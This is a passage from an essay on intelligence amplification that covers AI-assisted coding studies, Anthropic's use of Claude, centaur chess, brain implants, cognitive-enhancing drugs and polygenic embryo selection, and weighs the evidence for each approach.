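METR believes the true time savings were probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made the problem worse. Some developers also worked on something else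 while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR is now changing the design because it can no longer easily find people who will work without AI.

Both trials estimate *g*, the immediate gain. To estimate *k*, a researcher would have to track how much of the time saved went into making better tools.

### Anthropic's loop

AI companies come closer to Engelbart's arrangement because they use their product to build its successor. Anthropic described this practice when it applied to sell shares to the public. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. From July to September, the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

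That does not make the engineers 45 times as productive. Anthropic didn't say what counts as a contribution or how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Becker and colleagues timed tasks defined in advance because AI can write longer code that does the same job, which inflates line counts.

Even if all the code is useful, Yudkowsky's point about hidden work still applies. Suppose writing code took 40 per cent of an engineer's time in 2024 and is now 45 times as fast. Suppose also that everything else, such as deciding what to build and working out why an experiment failed, takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days would now take 61, making the engineer about 1.6 times as fast. If writing code had taken 85 per cent of the time, the share of Licklider's day that went on preparation, the project would take 17 days and the engineer would be about six times as fast.

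Some of the increase also comes from resources that Anthropic added. It had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April, the monthly value of that use has exceeded what the company spends on staff, excluding stock-based pay. Measuring *k* would require holding staff and computing power fixed and finding how much faster each model made the development of the next. Anthropic credits the loop with discoveries that let it train and run models with fewer resources, and these would count towards *k*, but the published totals don't separate them from the effect of spending more.

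There is better evidence that AI is starting to help with the part of research that Engelbart's tools didn't. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing what to try next is much closer to invention than cutting and pasting. If AI can do this well, Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure no longer implies that *k* must stay low.

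### Smarter people, or less work for people

If *k* does rise for this reason, the loop depends increasingly on the machine. One developer told METR that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Engelbart made a similar comparison in 1962, when he hoped for gains in thinking as large as those in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. Those gains in travel came from better vehicles, though, and didn't make people better walkers.

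Engelbart would still have called this intelligence amplification, since he was concerned with the combined ability of person and tool. His report even includes a fictional scene in which the tool leads. A researcher named Joe needs to define a new concept and lets the computer run the process by asking him questions, so he doesn't have to remember the rules of the analysis. Joe remarks that the roles have reversed a little, since people used to label material to help the computer navigate it and now the computer labels it for them.

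A surgeon who needs to analyse brain scans can use any program that works, whoever wrote it. But to decide whether a patient's affections have changed for the worse, the surgeon needs to understand the answer, and a tool that gives it without an explanation doesn't provide that understanding.

So far, people supply much of the direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This looks like the partnership that Licklider wanted, but it also suggests that the tool is most useful to people who already understand the problem. It may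 therefore help less with problems that nobody understands yet.

These figures are mainly evidence that work is passing from people to machines. None of them measures how well the engineers reason on their own. The engineers may well be learning a great deal from Claude, but they could also produce far more code while learning nothing new, and a count of code contributions would look the same either way.

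The change in their work also makes it harder to meet Engelbart's condition that people and tools evolve together. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line. If checking one engineer's daily output took an hour in 2024, checking 45 times as much at the same pace would take 45 hours. Reviewers can read a sample, rely on automatic tests, or ask Claude to check the work. Anthropic already uses Claude to review code and automate safety audits. Engelbart's researchers could throw away a bad tool because they used it themselves and saw what it did. Reviewers who depend on a tool to find its own faults need some other reason to trust it.

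## Vinge's 1993 case for joining people to computers

Engelbart relied on better tools and did not try to change the brain. In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium that the same kind of research could eventually produce minds beyond the human level. He expected such minds within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Most people who discussed this were thinking of AI, but Vinge suggested the alternative of joining people to computers more and more closely until the combination counted as superhuman.

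He thought this was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. Someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. That score would measure the person and computer together, and the person might do no better than before without the computer.

### "A much easier road"

Vinge called amplification "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He assumed that AI researchers would have to work out what people really are and then build a machine with all the same qualities, while researchers working on amplification would only have to add to what people already had.

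The comparison has held up poorly because AI developers found that they could train large networks and let the abilities develop, without first explaining how people think. AlphaZero, which beat the best conventional chess software in 2017, learned by playing against itself, and its developers did not need to understand how a grandmaster thinks. Vinge may have been right about how hard amplification is but wrong about whether amplification or AI was the faster route.

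Most of the projects Vinge proposed needed only ordinary computer science. He wanted displays that would let people use their intuition on search problems usually left to machines, and advice programs that took guidance as well as gave it. He also wanted artists and chess players to work with computers as partners, and people to have network access away from their desks, which smartphones now provide. Like Engelbart, he was interested in software for groups. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all.

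He also considered wiring computers into the brain. A slow link seemed feasible to him, because people learn flexibly enough that surgeons might not have to choose exactly the right neurons. Even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients who otherwise had to communicate through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but its builders would need to know in detail how vision is wired and to place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a channel to those the brain already has would be much harder still.

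On this account, the understanding premise applies to fast links but hardly at all to slow ones, because with a slow link the brain does most of the adapting. For fast links, Vinge suggested putting the electrodes into an animal embryo and letting the brain develop around them. The engineers might then need to understand less, but they would have to wait for the animal to grow up before they could see the result.

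### Why easier did not mean safer

Vinge had hoped to find some clearly safer approaches among these proposals, but he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options. He feared a "sinister elite" because humans evolved to be competitive, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign.

On his view, then, amplification is both easy and dangerous because it starts with an existing human mind. A mechanic can fit a bigger engine to an old car more easily than she can design a new car, but the old car keeps its old brakes. Yudkowsky and Soares find it reassuring that an augmented person keeps human motives, but they are comparing that person with an AI whose motives they expect to be far worse, whereas Vinge allowed that a designed mind might be better. Vinge claimed only that amplification is easier, which doesn't settle whether it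 is safer.

He also did not say who would check each step. He doubted that people could confine a superhuman machine, and he gave no reason why they would do better with a superhuman person.

His later remarks partly answer this. In notes added in 2003, Vinge wrote that planning would be much more feasible if the transition to superhuman control took decades rather than a few hundred hours. By 2005 he was suggesting that amplification could help researchers keep up as events accelerated, which could allow some thought and control even if it might not slow anything down. He still took the danger of evolved aggression seriously, and credited the point to his friend Mike Gannis, who joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, there was only one person he would trust to go first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge proposed encouraging public research, because nobody could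 ban secret military research, and letting as many people as possible benefit. A large, well-informed public offers some protection, but he did not say what it should look for or how it could stop a project that was going wrong.

### Teams that beat the machines

One of Vinge's projects has been tried for a long time in chess. He wanted tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, to find out whether a person working with a program that already beat almost everyone could play better than the program alone. Chess games also have a result, so nobody has to judge whether the team is thinking well.

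Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was "the highest level of chess ever played". Later "freestyle" events allowed any mixture of people and programs, and players called the mixed teams centaurs. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won a freestyle tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at getting the programs to analyze positions deeply, in a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*.

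*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in those years. It uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate both. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's moves most often, 85 were freestyle. The computers' mistakes were slightly smaller on average.

The teams still had an edge in 2014. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reported on a tournament he was directing. Centaurs had played 96 games against unaided programs and led by 53.5 points to 42.5, equivalent to about 40 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, who moves first, so Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening.

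Centaurs were supposed to be good at comparing programs, and one of his examples shows both what this could add and how easily a player could fail to do it. A player with a winning attack traded pieces into a drawn endgame because the programs rated the attack as no better than a draw. In a later test, one of them, Houdini, took 80 minutes even to suggest the winning move, but Stockfish found it in three minutes. The player's opponent had seen the move during the game, using a third program.

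### When the human stopped adding strength

By 2017 centaurs had almost lost their edge over engines. That year's freestyle event had a prize fund of $20,000, and about nine games in ten were drawn. A competitor calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds, leaving out disconnections and blunders, most of which were mouse slips. The best regular engine entry had performed at 2600 and the best centaur at 2589, according to Ozymandias in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought that a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that the choice was "more a question of style than one of strength".

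People remained competitive for longer in correspondence chess, where they have days to think about a move. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game he won with a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs of the time to calculate. The programs favored a line that gained a pawn but led to a blocked, drawn endgame.

Then programs began using neural networks to evaluate positions. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish in 2017, winning 28 and losing none. Stockfish later adopted a neural network too, and *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the improvement from that release at roughly 130 Elo points, about three times the centaurs' lead in 2014. Stockfish was free and ran on a laptop. Players preparing for games could now treat its recommended move as the best one and concentrate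 on understanding it.

Edwards won the 32nd correspondence world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game, he needed 37 moves to get an opposing pawn to advance to the square he wanted. Getting it to advance one more square would have taken over 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, long enough for the rules to allow a draw. In the 34th final, which began in December 2024, 54 per cent of the games had finished by August 2026, all as draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026). A program now does even the centaur's old job of deciding which program to trust, as Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes.

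This can happen even if the player gets no worse at chess. Suppose a player catches half of a program's mistakes but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its good moves. If the program errs on 10 moves in 100, the player corrects 5 and spoils about 2. If it errs on only one, the player corrects half a mistake on average and still spoils about 2. With these figures, the player does more harm than good once the program errs on fewer than about 4 moves in 100. Ciancarini and Pareschi call a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel" in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026).

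The draws make it hard to conclude that people now have nothing to offer. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many of these players believe, two nearly perfect sides will draw no matter what the humans contribute. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) simulated teams that paired a strong engine with a network trained to imitate human moves, and found that such a team could in principle gain a great deal if the right partner chose at the right moment. But an expert could identify only a small part of these opportunities. People may still have good moves to offer without knowing when to choose them over the engine's.

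Ciancarini and Pareschi separate two questions that the early successes had run together. If *P* is performance, *H* the human and *A* the AI, then

augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)

synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)}.

If a person scores 40, a program 80 and the two together 70, augmentation is +30 and synergy is −10.

Most research outside chess has also found positive augmentation and negative synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, puts average augmentation at 0.53 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would place a typical assisted person above about 70 per cent of unassisted ones. Average synergy is −0.35, although results vary widely between studies. Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers ran the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*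 (2025) re-examined 74 earlier studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn, for instance by not telling them how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people got this feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. But centaur players learned the result of every game, and the programs still overtook them.

Negative synergy matters less for the bootstrapping problem if nobody can trust the machine to work alone. A team that performs worse than its AI alone but better than its human alone may still be the best helper available. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that researchers could let an AI choose routine experiments while people approve the hazardous or irreversible ones. Chess shows how much of a handicap a human partner can become, but it doesn't test that arrangement, because the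 goal never changes and a bad move harms nobody. Vinge believed that competition would defeat any attempt to forbid automation, and the same pressure would fall on anyone who kept a person on the team for safety.

Another use of a chess program comes closer to making a person smarter. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better without the machine, although four people is a very small sample.

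### Brain implants so far

Vinge's slow link between brain and computer now exists. In 2023 a woman who had lost her speech to ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control, put 62 words per minute on a screen by trying to talk, as Brown University (2023) reported. Another team reached 78 in the same month, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest communication speed using a Brain-Computer Interface*. Recent advances are partly in where and how people can use the devices. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes a trial, published in June 2026, that tested a speech implant in the home of participant Casey Harrell. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a man paralysed by a spinal injury typed about 22 words per minute through an implant by imagining that he was tapping the keys. The website Live in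 the Future gives 27.3 words per minute as the average for able-bodied people of his age typing on a phone.

We can compare these speeds with Vinge's figures by counting six characters per word, including the space, and just under five bits per character, which is enough to pick one of 27 equally likely symbols. This overestimates the information in real English, which is much more predictable.

| Link | Words per minute | Bits per second |
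|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, 2026 | 22 | about 10 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | about 30 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 78 | about 37 |
| Vinge's useful link for stroke patients | | 100 |
| Paradromics device benchmark | | over 200 |
| Vinge's optic nerve link | | about 1,000,000 |

Paradromics' *Clinical Study* provides the benchmark, a measurement of how much information the company's implant can carry. No patient communicates at that speed. Patients have benefited from speeds well below Vinge's 100 bits per second. His fast link would need about 5,000 times the benchmark's capacity.

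Vinge was roughly right that a slow link needs little knowledge of the brain. Surgeons place the electrodes in a region known to control speech or movement, and software learns which signals go with which words. He had expected the patient's brain to do more of the adapting.

None of these implants has improved a healthy person's reasoning. The trials are for people with paralysis, and they measure how well the participants communicate. A healthy person can already type or talk at least as fast, and can already take in information quickly through the eyes. The devices also only transmit words the patient has already thought of. To improve the thinking itself, a device would probably have to change signals inside the brain, and Vinge's slow link offers little guidance on how to do that. The results would also be harder to check. Harrell can tell at once whether the device has produced the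 words he meant, but someone whose reasoning had changed would have to use that same reasoning to judge the change.

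## Altering the brain without being able to predict the side effects

Drugs and operations that change reasoning may also change other things. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Algernon's Law* gives a general reason to expect this. He named it after the laboratory mouse that becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), the post that announced the essay, applied the law to "any simple enhancement of the human mind". The essay's 1999 version is narrower: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage."

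If a single mutation could make people much more intelligent without any drawback, its carriers would presumably have had more surviving children, and the mutation would have spread to everyone. This has not happened, so either the mutation never occurred or it had a drawback that outweighed the benefit. Yudkowsky thought that all the major mutations had probably occurred already, which makes a drawback the more likely explanation. A surgeon who produces the same change by other means should expect the same drawback, even if nobody can predict what it is.

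Yudkowsky offered Algernon's Law as a rule of thumb, like Murphy's Law, that people should know before they try to get round it. *What is Algernon's Law?* notes that some readers apply it more strictly, to every kind of biological enhancement. Yudkowsky listed several ways round it. An enhancement may reduce a person's reproductive success in a way that they can live with or don't mind at all. Designers can also combine changes that would each be harmful alone, which evolution would take an enormously long time to do.

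### Robbing Peter to pay Paul

Yudkowsky's main proposal accepted that strengthening one ability would weaken others. In a mailing-list reply, he described it as "robbing Peter to pay Paul", meaning that it would move neurons from one ability to another (Yudkowsky, 1999). He supposed that the brain gives more neurons to whatever is most active, especially in childhood, so constantly stimulating one ability would enlarge it and shrink others.

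It was hard to know where to stimulate, because abilities such as working out causes don't have a clear location in the brain. Many emotions do, and Yudkowsky guessed that particular emotions had evolved to call up particular kinds of thinking. Despair, for example, might start a search for causes, because someone who keeps failing needs to know why. Stimulating the emotion might then strengthen the ability.

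His main human evidence was himself. He believed he had been born with an imbalance of this kind, which made him unusually good at causal analysis but left him with little mental energy and poor short-term planning. He admitted that he could not have described these traits this way before he had the theory, which made them suspect as evidence for it.

Yudkowsky expected the strengthened ability to deprive some other abilities of resources and to distort how the rest worked. The person might lose more than they gained. He still thought the change could be worthwhile for humanity, because someone with an unprecedented talent might solve problems nobody else could, and other people could make up for the blind spots. That is a reasonable argument for having such a person on a research team, but not for letting them design the next augmentation alone.

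He also considered removing boredom and frustration so that people could work on a problem for weeks without tiring of it, but he noticed that frustration also prompts people to abandon methods that aren't working. The *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and then comes out to fetch the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. A person would get frustrated and try something else. A researcher who could not feel frustration might work happily for months on an approach that was never going to succeed, and would probably consider the treatment an improvement.

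### Chimpanzees, then children

Because he saw no way to predict the side effects, Yudkowsky relied mostly on trials for safety. The experimenters would first keep chimpanzees under stimulation for a year. If the animals died, the experimenters should find out why before trying the method on humans. They would then move on to children, who would have to give informed consent themselves rather than leave it to their parents. When a correspondent asked in 1999 whether people were evolved enough to use such enhancements without tremendous risk, he answered "of course not" and called it a "necessary risk".

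This sequence has several problems. Tests on chimpanzees can show that a treatment causes seizures or death, but not how it affects a person's ability to follow a proof or judge a friend's character. Chimpanzees lack most of the abilities that Yudkowsky wanted to strengthen, and many of those that a person might lose. A year is also short compared with a human childhood.

The children could not give informed consent either, because on Yudkowsky's own account nobody could tell them what the side effects would be. An adult volunteer would not know the side effects either, but would have some experience of making serious decisions under uncertainty and a settled character to compare with the result. The effects would also be hardest to reverse in children. Yudkowsky chose them because their brains are still allocating neurons, but for the same reason, an ability that had failed to develop might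 not develop after the stimulation was switched off years later.

It would be safer to begin with adults and with changes they can reverse. One candidate, from Yudkowsky's essay, is to find whatever the brain uses to explain away unwelcome evidence and give people an off switch for it, or just a warning light. He thought this might add as much to intelligence as all his other techniques together, and that it would be reversible and relatively cheap. But nobody knew whether the brain had a separate part for rationalisation. Yudkowsky later put his effort into AI instead.

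### Why evolution has not already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the law into a question about each proposed change: if it would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. An experimenter who has no good answer should suspect a hidden drawback. A good answer removes that reason for suspicion. Finding one may take much less knowledge than the understanding premise requires, because the experimenter needs to know why people lack the trait, not everything the change will do to the brain.

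Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a superb engineer and describe three situations in which a much worse engineer could still improve on evolution's design.

The trade-offs that shaped the human brain have changed. Adapting it to new conditions may not require the ability to design one, just as someone who could never design a car can still fit it with better tyres for icy roads. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. For people who were often hungry, a slightly larger or more active brain could have needed more food than they could spare. Most people in rich countries could supply the extra energy by eating a little more. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore see no evolutionary objection to moderately increasing brain growth before birth, or to prolonging it in infancy.

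However, the likely gain is small. They give a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, gives about 0.4. Even if the whole correlation were due to size causing ability, a brain one standard deviation larger would add only 5 or 6 IQ points.

Another possible answer is that people want something different from what evolution favours. Contraception is the clearest example, since natural selection would not favour a convenient way to avoid having children. Bostrom and Sandberg also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. A compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared an enemy who later came back to kill him, but being readier to spare enemies could be good for society now. This answer requires the experimenter to identify the reproductive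 disadvantage and decide that it is acceptable. Someone who wants to improve mathematical ability and can't think of any disadvantage has reason to worry, because the real one might be a serious illness.

The remaining answer is that evolution could not make the change. It could not build silicon chips into the brain. People might be healthier without an appendix, but evolution may be unable to remove it, because the appendix would have to shrink first and a smaller one is more likely to become infected. In other cases there has not been enough time. Selection for digesting milk in adulthood began only about 5,000 to 10,000 years ago, and about 35 per cent of adults can now do so. The others can take a pill containing the enzyme they lack.

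The time a mutation takes to spread also limits Yudkowsky's argument. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1 per cent reproductive advantage would need 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population, while one with a 10 per cent advantage would need 2,300 years. A variant that helps a great deal would probably have spread long ago, but one that helps a little may be rare because it is still spreading, so its rarity is not evidence of a hidden disadvantage. The law is therefore much more convincing with the word "major" in it, and is a weaker argument against choosing among the many small genetic differences that people already have.

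### Permission to try

Bostrom and Sandberg regard their question, why evolution didn't already make a change, as a supplement to clinical trials. It can help researchers choose what to test and decide how far to trust a good result, but a satisfactory answer only justifies running a trial. The drug might still damage the liver. There could also be two separate reasons why evolution didn't make the change, and the experimenter may have found only one.

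Modafinil, a drug prescribed to keep people with narcolepsy awake, doesn't clearly pass Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary test. One purpose of sleep is to save energy, which matters less when food is plentiful. But sleep has other functions that researchers understand poorly, so a person who sleeps less may be giving up something important. In such cases Bostrom and Sandberg recommend great caution rather than a ban, and accept that animal studies or long experience with the drug can provide enough assurance without an evolutionary explanation.

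This weakens the understanding premise, at least for modest changes. But a plausible story about hunter-gatherers is easy to invent and hard to test, and an experimenter who is eager to proceed will usually be able to think of one. The answers are also less reassuring for strong amplification. A shortage of food might explain why people did not evolve slightly better brains, but it would be rash to conclude that only a shortage of food kept our ancestors from reaching an IQ of 205.

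### What "smart drugs" do for healthy adults

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of modafinil, methylphenidate (Ritalin) and d-amphetamine in healthy people. The participants had slept normally and took cognitive tests after a single dose or on the first day of treatment.

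For each test, the researchers subtracted the average score on placebo from the average score on the drug and divided the difference by the standard deviation. The last column of the table converts the result into the rank a person of average ability taking the drug would reach among people who had not taken it, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Drug and type of test | Effect in standard deviations | New rank of an average person |
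|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, all tests | 0.12 | 55th percentile |
| Modafinil, updating memory | 0.28 | 61st |
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 | 58th |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 67th |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 66th |
| Methylphenidate, holding back a response | 0.27 | 61st |
| d-Amphetamine | none found | |

Effects of 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations would be about 2 and 3 points on an IQ test, although most of the tests used were not IQ tests. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) reported almost the same effect for modafinil across 19 trials, 0.10 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15). Doubling the dose from 100 to 200 milligrams made no significant difference. Roberts and colleagues add that users think more highly of these drugs than the evidence warrants. METR's programmers made a similar mistake when they thought they were working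 faster but had slowed down.

Simple tests may understate a drug's benefit because healthy people already do well on them. *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (Battleday and Brem, 2015) found that modafinil consistently improved attention, learning and the control of thought when researchers used more complex tests, and it found no general pattern of side effects. Later work with demanding tasks has been less encouraging. In one experiment, methylphenidate did not raise exam marks (*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*), and in a trial with a harder kind of problem, the drugs made people think less well.

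### More effort, worse thinking

In that trial, reported in *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £9, and two others weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £7 each. The obvious method is to start with the item worth the most per kilogram. That is the £9 item, but it leaves no room for either of the others. The two lighter items fit together and are worth £14. With 10 or 12 items, as in the trial, people need to search systematically.

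The volunteers were 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Over four sessions at least a week apart, each took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine (d-amphetamine) and a placebo, one per session, in varying order. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. In each session they tried eight problems twice.

The participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But the items they packed were worth slightly less on the drugs, even though they tried harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, they also moved items in and out of the bag six or seven more times per attempt. On all three drugs, each move added less value. Their first full bag was also closer to a random choice, which suggests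 they were searching less systematically.

People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's results on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. If the scores had been mostly noise, the correlation should have been near zero. Other researchers would need to repeat this with more than 40 people before anyone could rely on it. If they confirm it, these drugs are worst for the people a project on strong amplification would most want to recruit.

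This trial supports the understanding premise better than the small averages do, because two ways of predicting the harm failed. The researchers knew that the drugs increase dopamine and norepinephrine, chemicals that affect motivation, and expected more effort to lead to better results. Effort did increase, but results did not improve. The researchers also gave the volunteers standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time. Neither a person's scores on these tests nor the drugs' effect on those scores predicted how the drugs would change that person's performance on the knapsack problem, so a safety check made up of such tests would have missed the harm.

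Even the basic account of how stimulants work has changed recently. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) found that drugs such as methylphenidate change the brain's systems for arousal and reward, not its attention networks as researchers had thought. This suggests that the drugs keep people alert and make a task seem more worth doing, which fits the knapsack volunteers, who worked harder without thinking better. It fits less well with Bostrom and colleagues, who had used these drugs as an example of a changed trade-off. They suggested that the drugs favour concentration over awareness of one's surroundings, which mattered more when there were predators about. Their explanation may be true of attention in general, but it would not have led anyone to look for the drawback that Bowman and colleagues found.

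Opponents of the understanding premise can also cite this history. Doctors prescribed stimulants for decades, and many patients benefited, even though the usual explanation of how the drugs worked was apparently wrong. But the doctors were treating people whose problems they could recognise, and could stop the drug if a patient got worse.

### Stimulating the brain from outside

Researchers have also tried passing weak electric currents through the scalp. This is much gentler than what Yudkowsky had in mind, and an experimenter can switch it off at once. The results are less consistent than those for drugs. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies in which healthy people had a single session of direct-current stimulation. They ran 59 analyses of its effects on thinking and found no significant effect in any. Other researchers have disputed how Horvath and colleagues combined the studies.

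One experiment found something much like Yudkowsky's exchange. In *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement* (2013), Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh trained healthy adults for six days to use an unfamiliar set of symbols for numbers. Stimulation over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, helped people learn the symbols but made them worse at using them automatically. Stimulation over part of the prefrontal cortex had the opposite effects. The experiment was small, but its design is useful here because it measured both learning and automatic use. Most studies of enhancement measure the ability researchers hope to improve, and a study that measured only learning would have reported the parietal stimulation as a success.

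### How little a small effect can prove

These results do not confirm Algernon's Law, even though people have looked for a simple way to become much smarter and have not found one. The law predicts that a major enhancement will have a cost, and none of these trials produced a major enhancement. A proper test would require producing a large gain and then looking for what the person had lost. We would also expect small effects if there were no such law and chemists had not found the right drug. They developed modafinil and methylphenidate as treatments, not as ways to make healthy people cleverer.

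Small effects also don't show that the drugs are harmless, because a small loss is as hard to detect as a small gain. If each volunteer takes both the drug and a placebo, and their two scores have a correlation of 0.7 (the figure Roberts and colleagues assumed where a study gave none), a trial needs about 120 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 470 for an effect of 0.1. The 48 studies of stimulants in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) had 1,409 participants, an average of 29 per study. Pooling studies helps only if many of them measure the same thing. Dozens have tested recall, but few have tested whether a drug makes people slightly worse at noticing that their approach is wrong.

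For one modest drug, researchers can solve this problem with larger trials and a wider range of tests. This becomes much less practical if they try to combine many small gains into a large one. At 0.21 standard deviations per drug, raising an average person by seven standard deviations would take 34 drugs, even if the gains simply added up, which is unlikely for drugs that act on the same few systems. Those 34 drugs would form 561 pairs that might interact badly. Testing each pair on 120 people would take more than 67,000 volunteers and would not cover combinations of three or more drugs.

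## Choosing genes without understanding how they work

A new drug puts the brain into a state that nobody has studied, so ruling out side effects takes many volunteers. Parents who choose among their own embryos face less uncertainty, because each embryo carries a mixture of genes that they might have passed on anyway. They need to predict how the embryos will differ as adults, without having to explain how the genes cause those differences.

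Choosing genes without understanding how they work is the strongest counterexample to the understanding premise. A change to the mind can be predicted without a theory of the mind, just as an insurer can predict that smokers will die younger without a theory of cancer. Defenders of the premise tend to assume otherwise. Algernon's Law is not much of an obstacle, because it is weakest for the many small genetic differences that people already have.

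### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

To build a polygenic score, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and look at the places where human DNA commonly varies. At each place, a person has zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. If each extra copy goes with an extra 0.02 IQ points on average, the variant gets a weight of 0.02. To score someone new, they multiply each weight by the number of copies that person carries and add up the results. Almost every weight is tiny, but there are thousands of them.

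A variant can be given weight in a genetic score without affecting intelligence. For example, a variant that happens to be common in families that can afford good schools will help predict test results across a population, but it is useless for choosing between two embryos who would grow up in the same home. Researchers therefore check whether the sibling with the higher genetic score also does better on the test. Each sibling inherits a random selection of the parents' genes, so this comparison is close to a randomised experiment.

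The clinic carries out ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF) with one extra test, and nobody changes any genes. Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them, and take a few cells from each embryo once it has started to grow. A laboratory reads the DNA and calculates the scores, and the doctors implant the embryo that ranks highest.

### The gain from choosing once

The expected gain over an average embryo from the same couple is

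gain = *E*<sub>*n*</sub> × *r* × *s*.

*E*<sub>*n*</sub> is how far above average the highest of *n* random scores from a normal distribution is expected to be, in standard deviations. The correlation *r* between score and trait within families is the fraction of that advantage that carries over to the trait. Multiplying by *s*, the trait's standard deviation among siblings, converts the result into points. For IQ, *s* is about 15/√2, or 10.6, instead of 15, because siblings are more alike than strangers.

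With ten embryos, *E*<sub>*n*</sub> is 1.54. If *r* is 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 IQ points.

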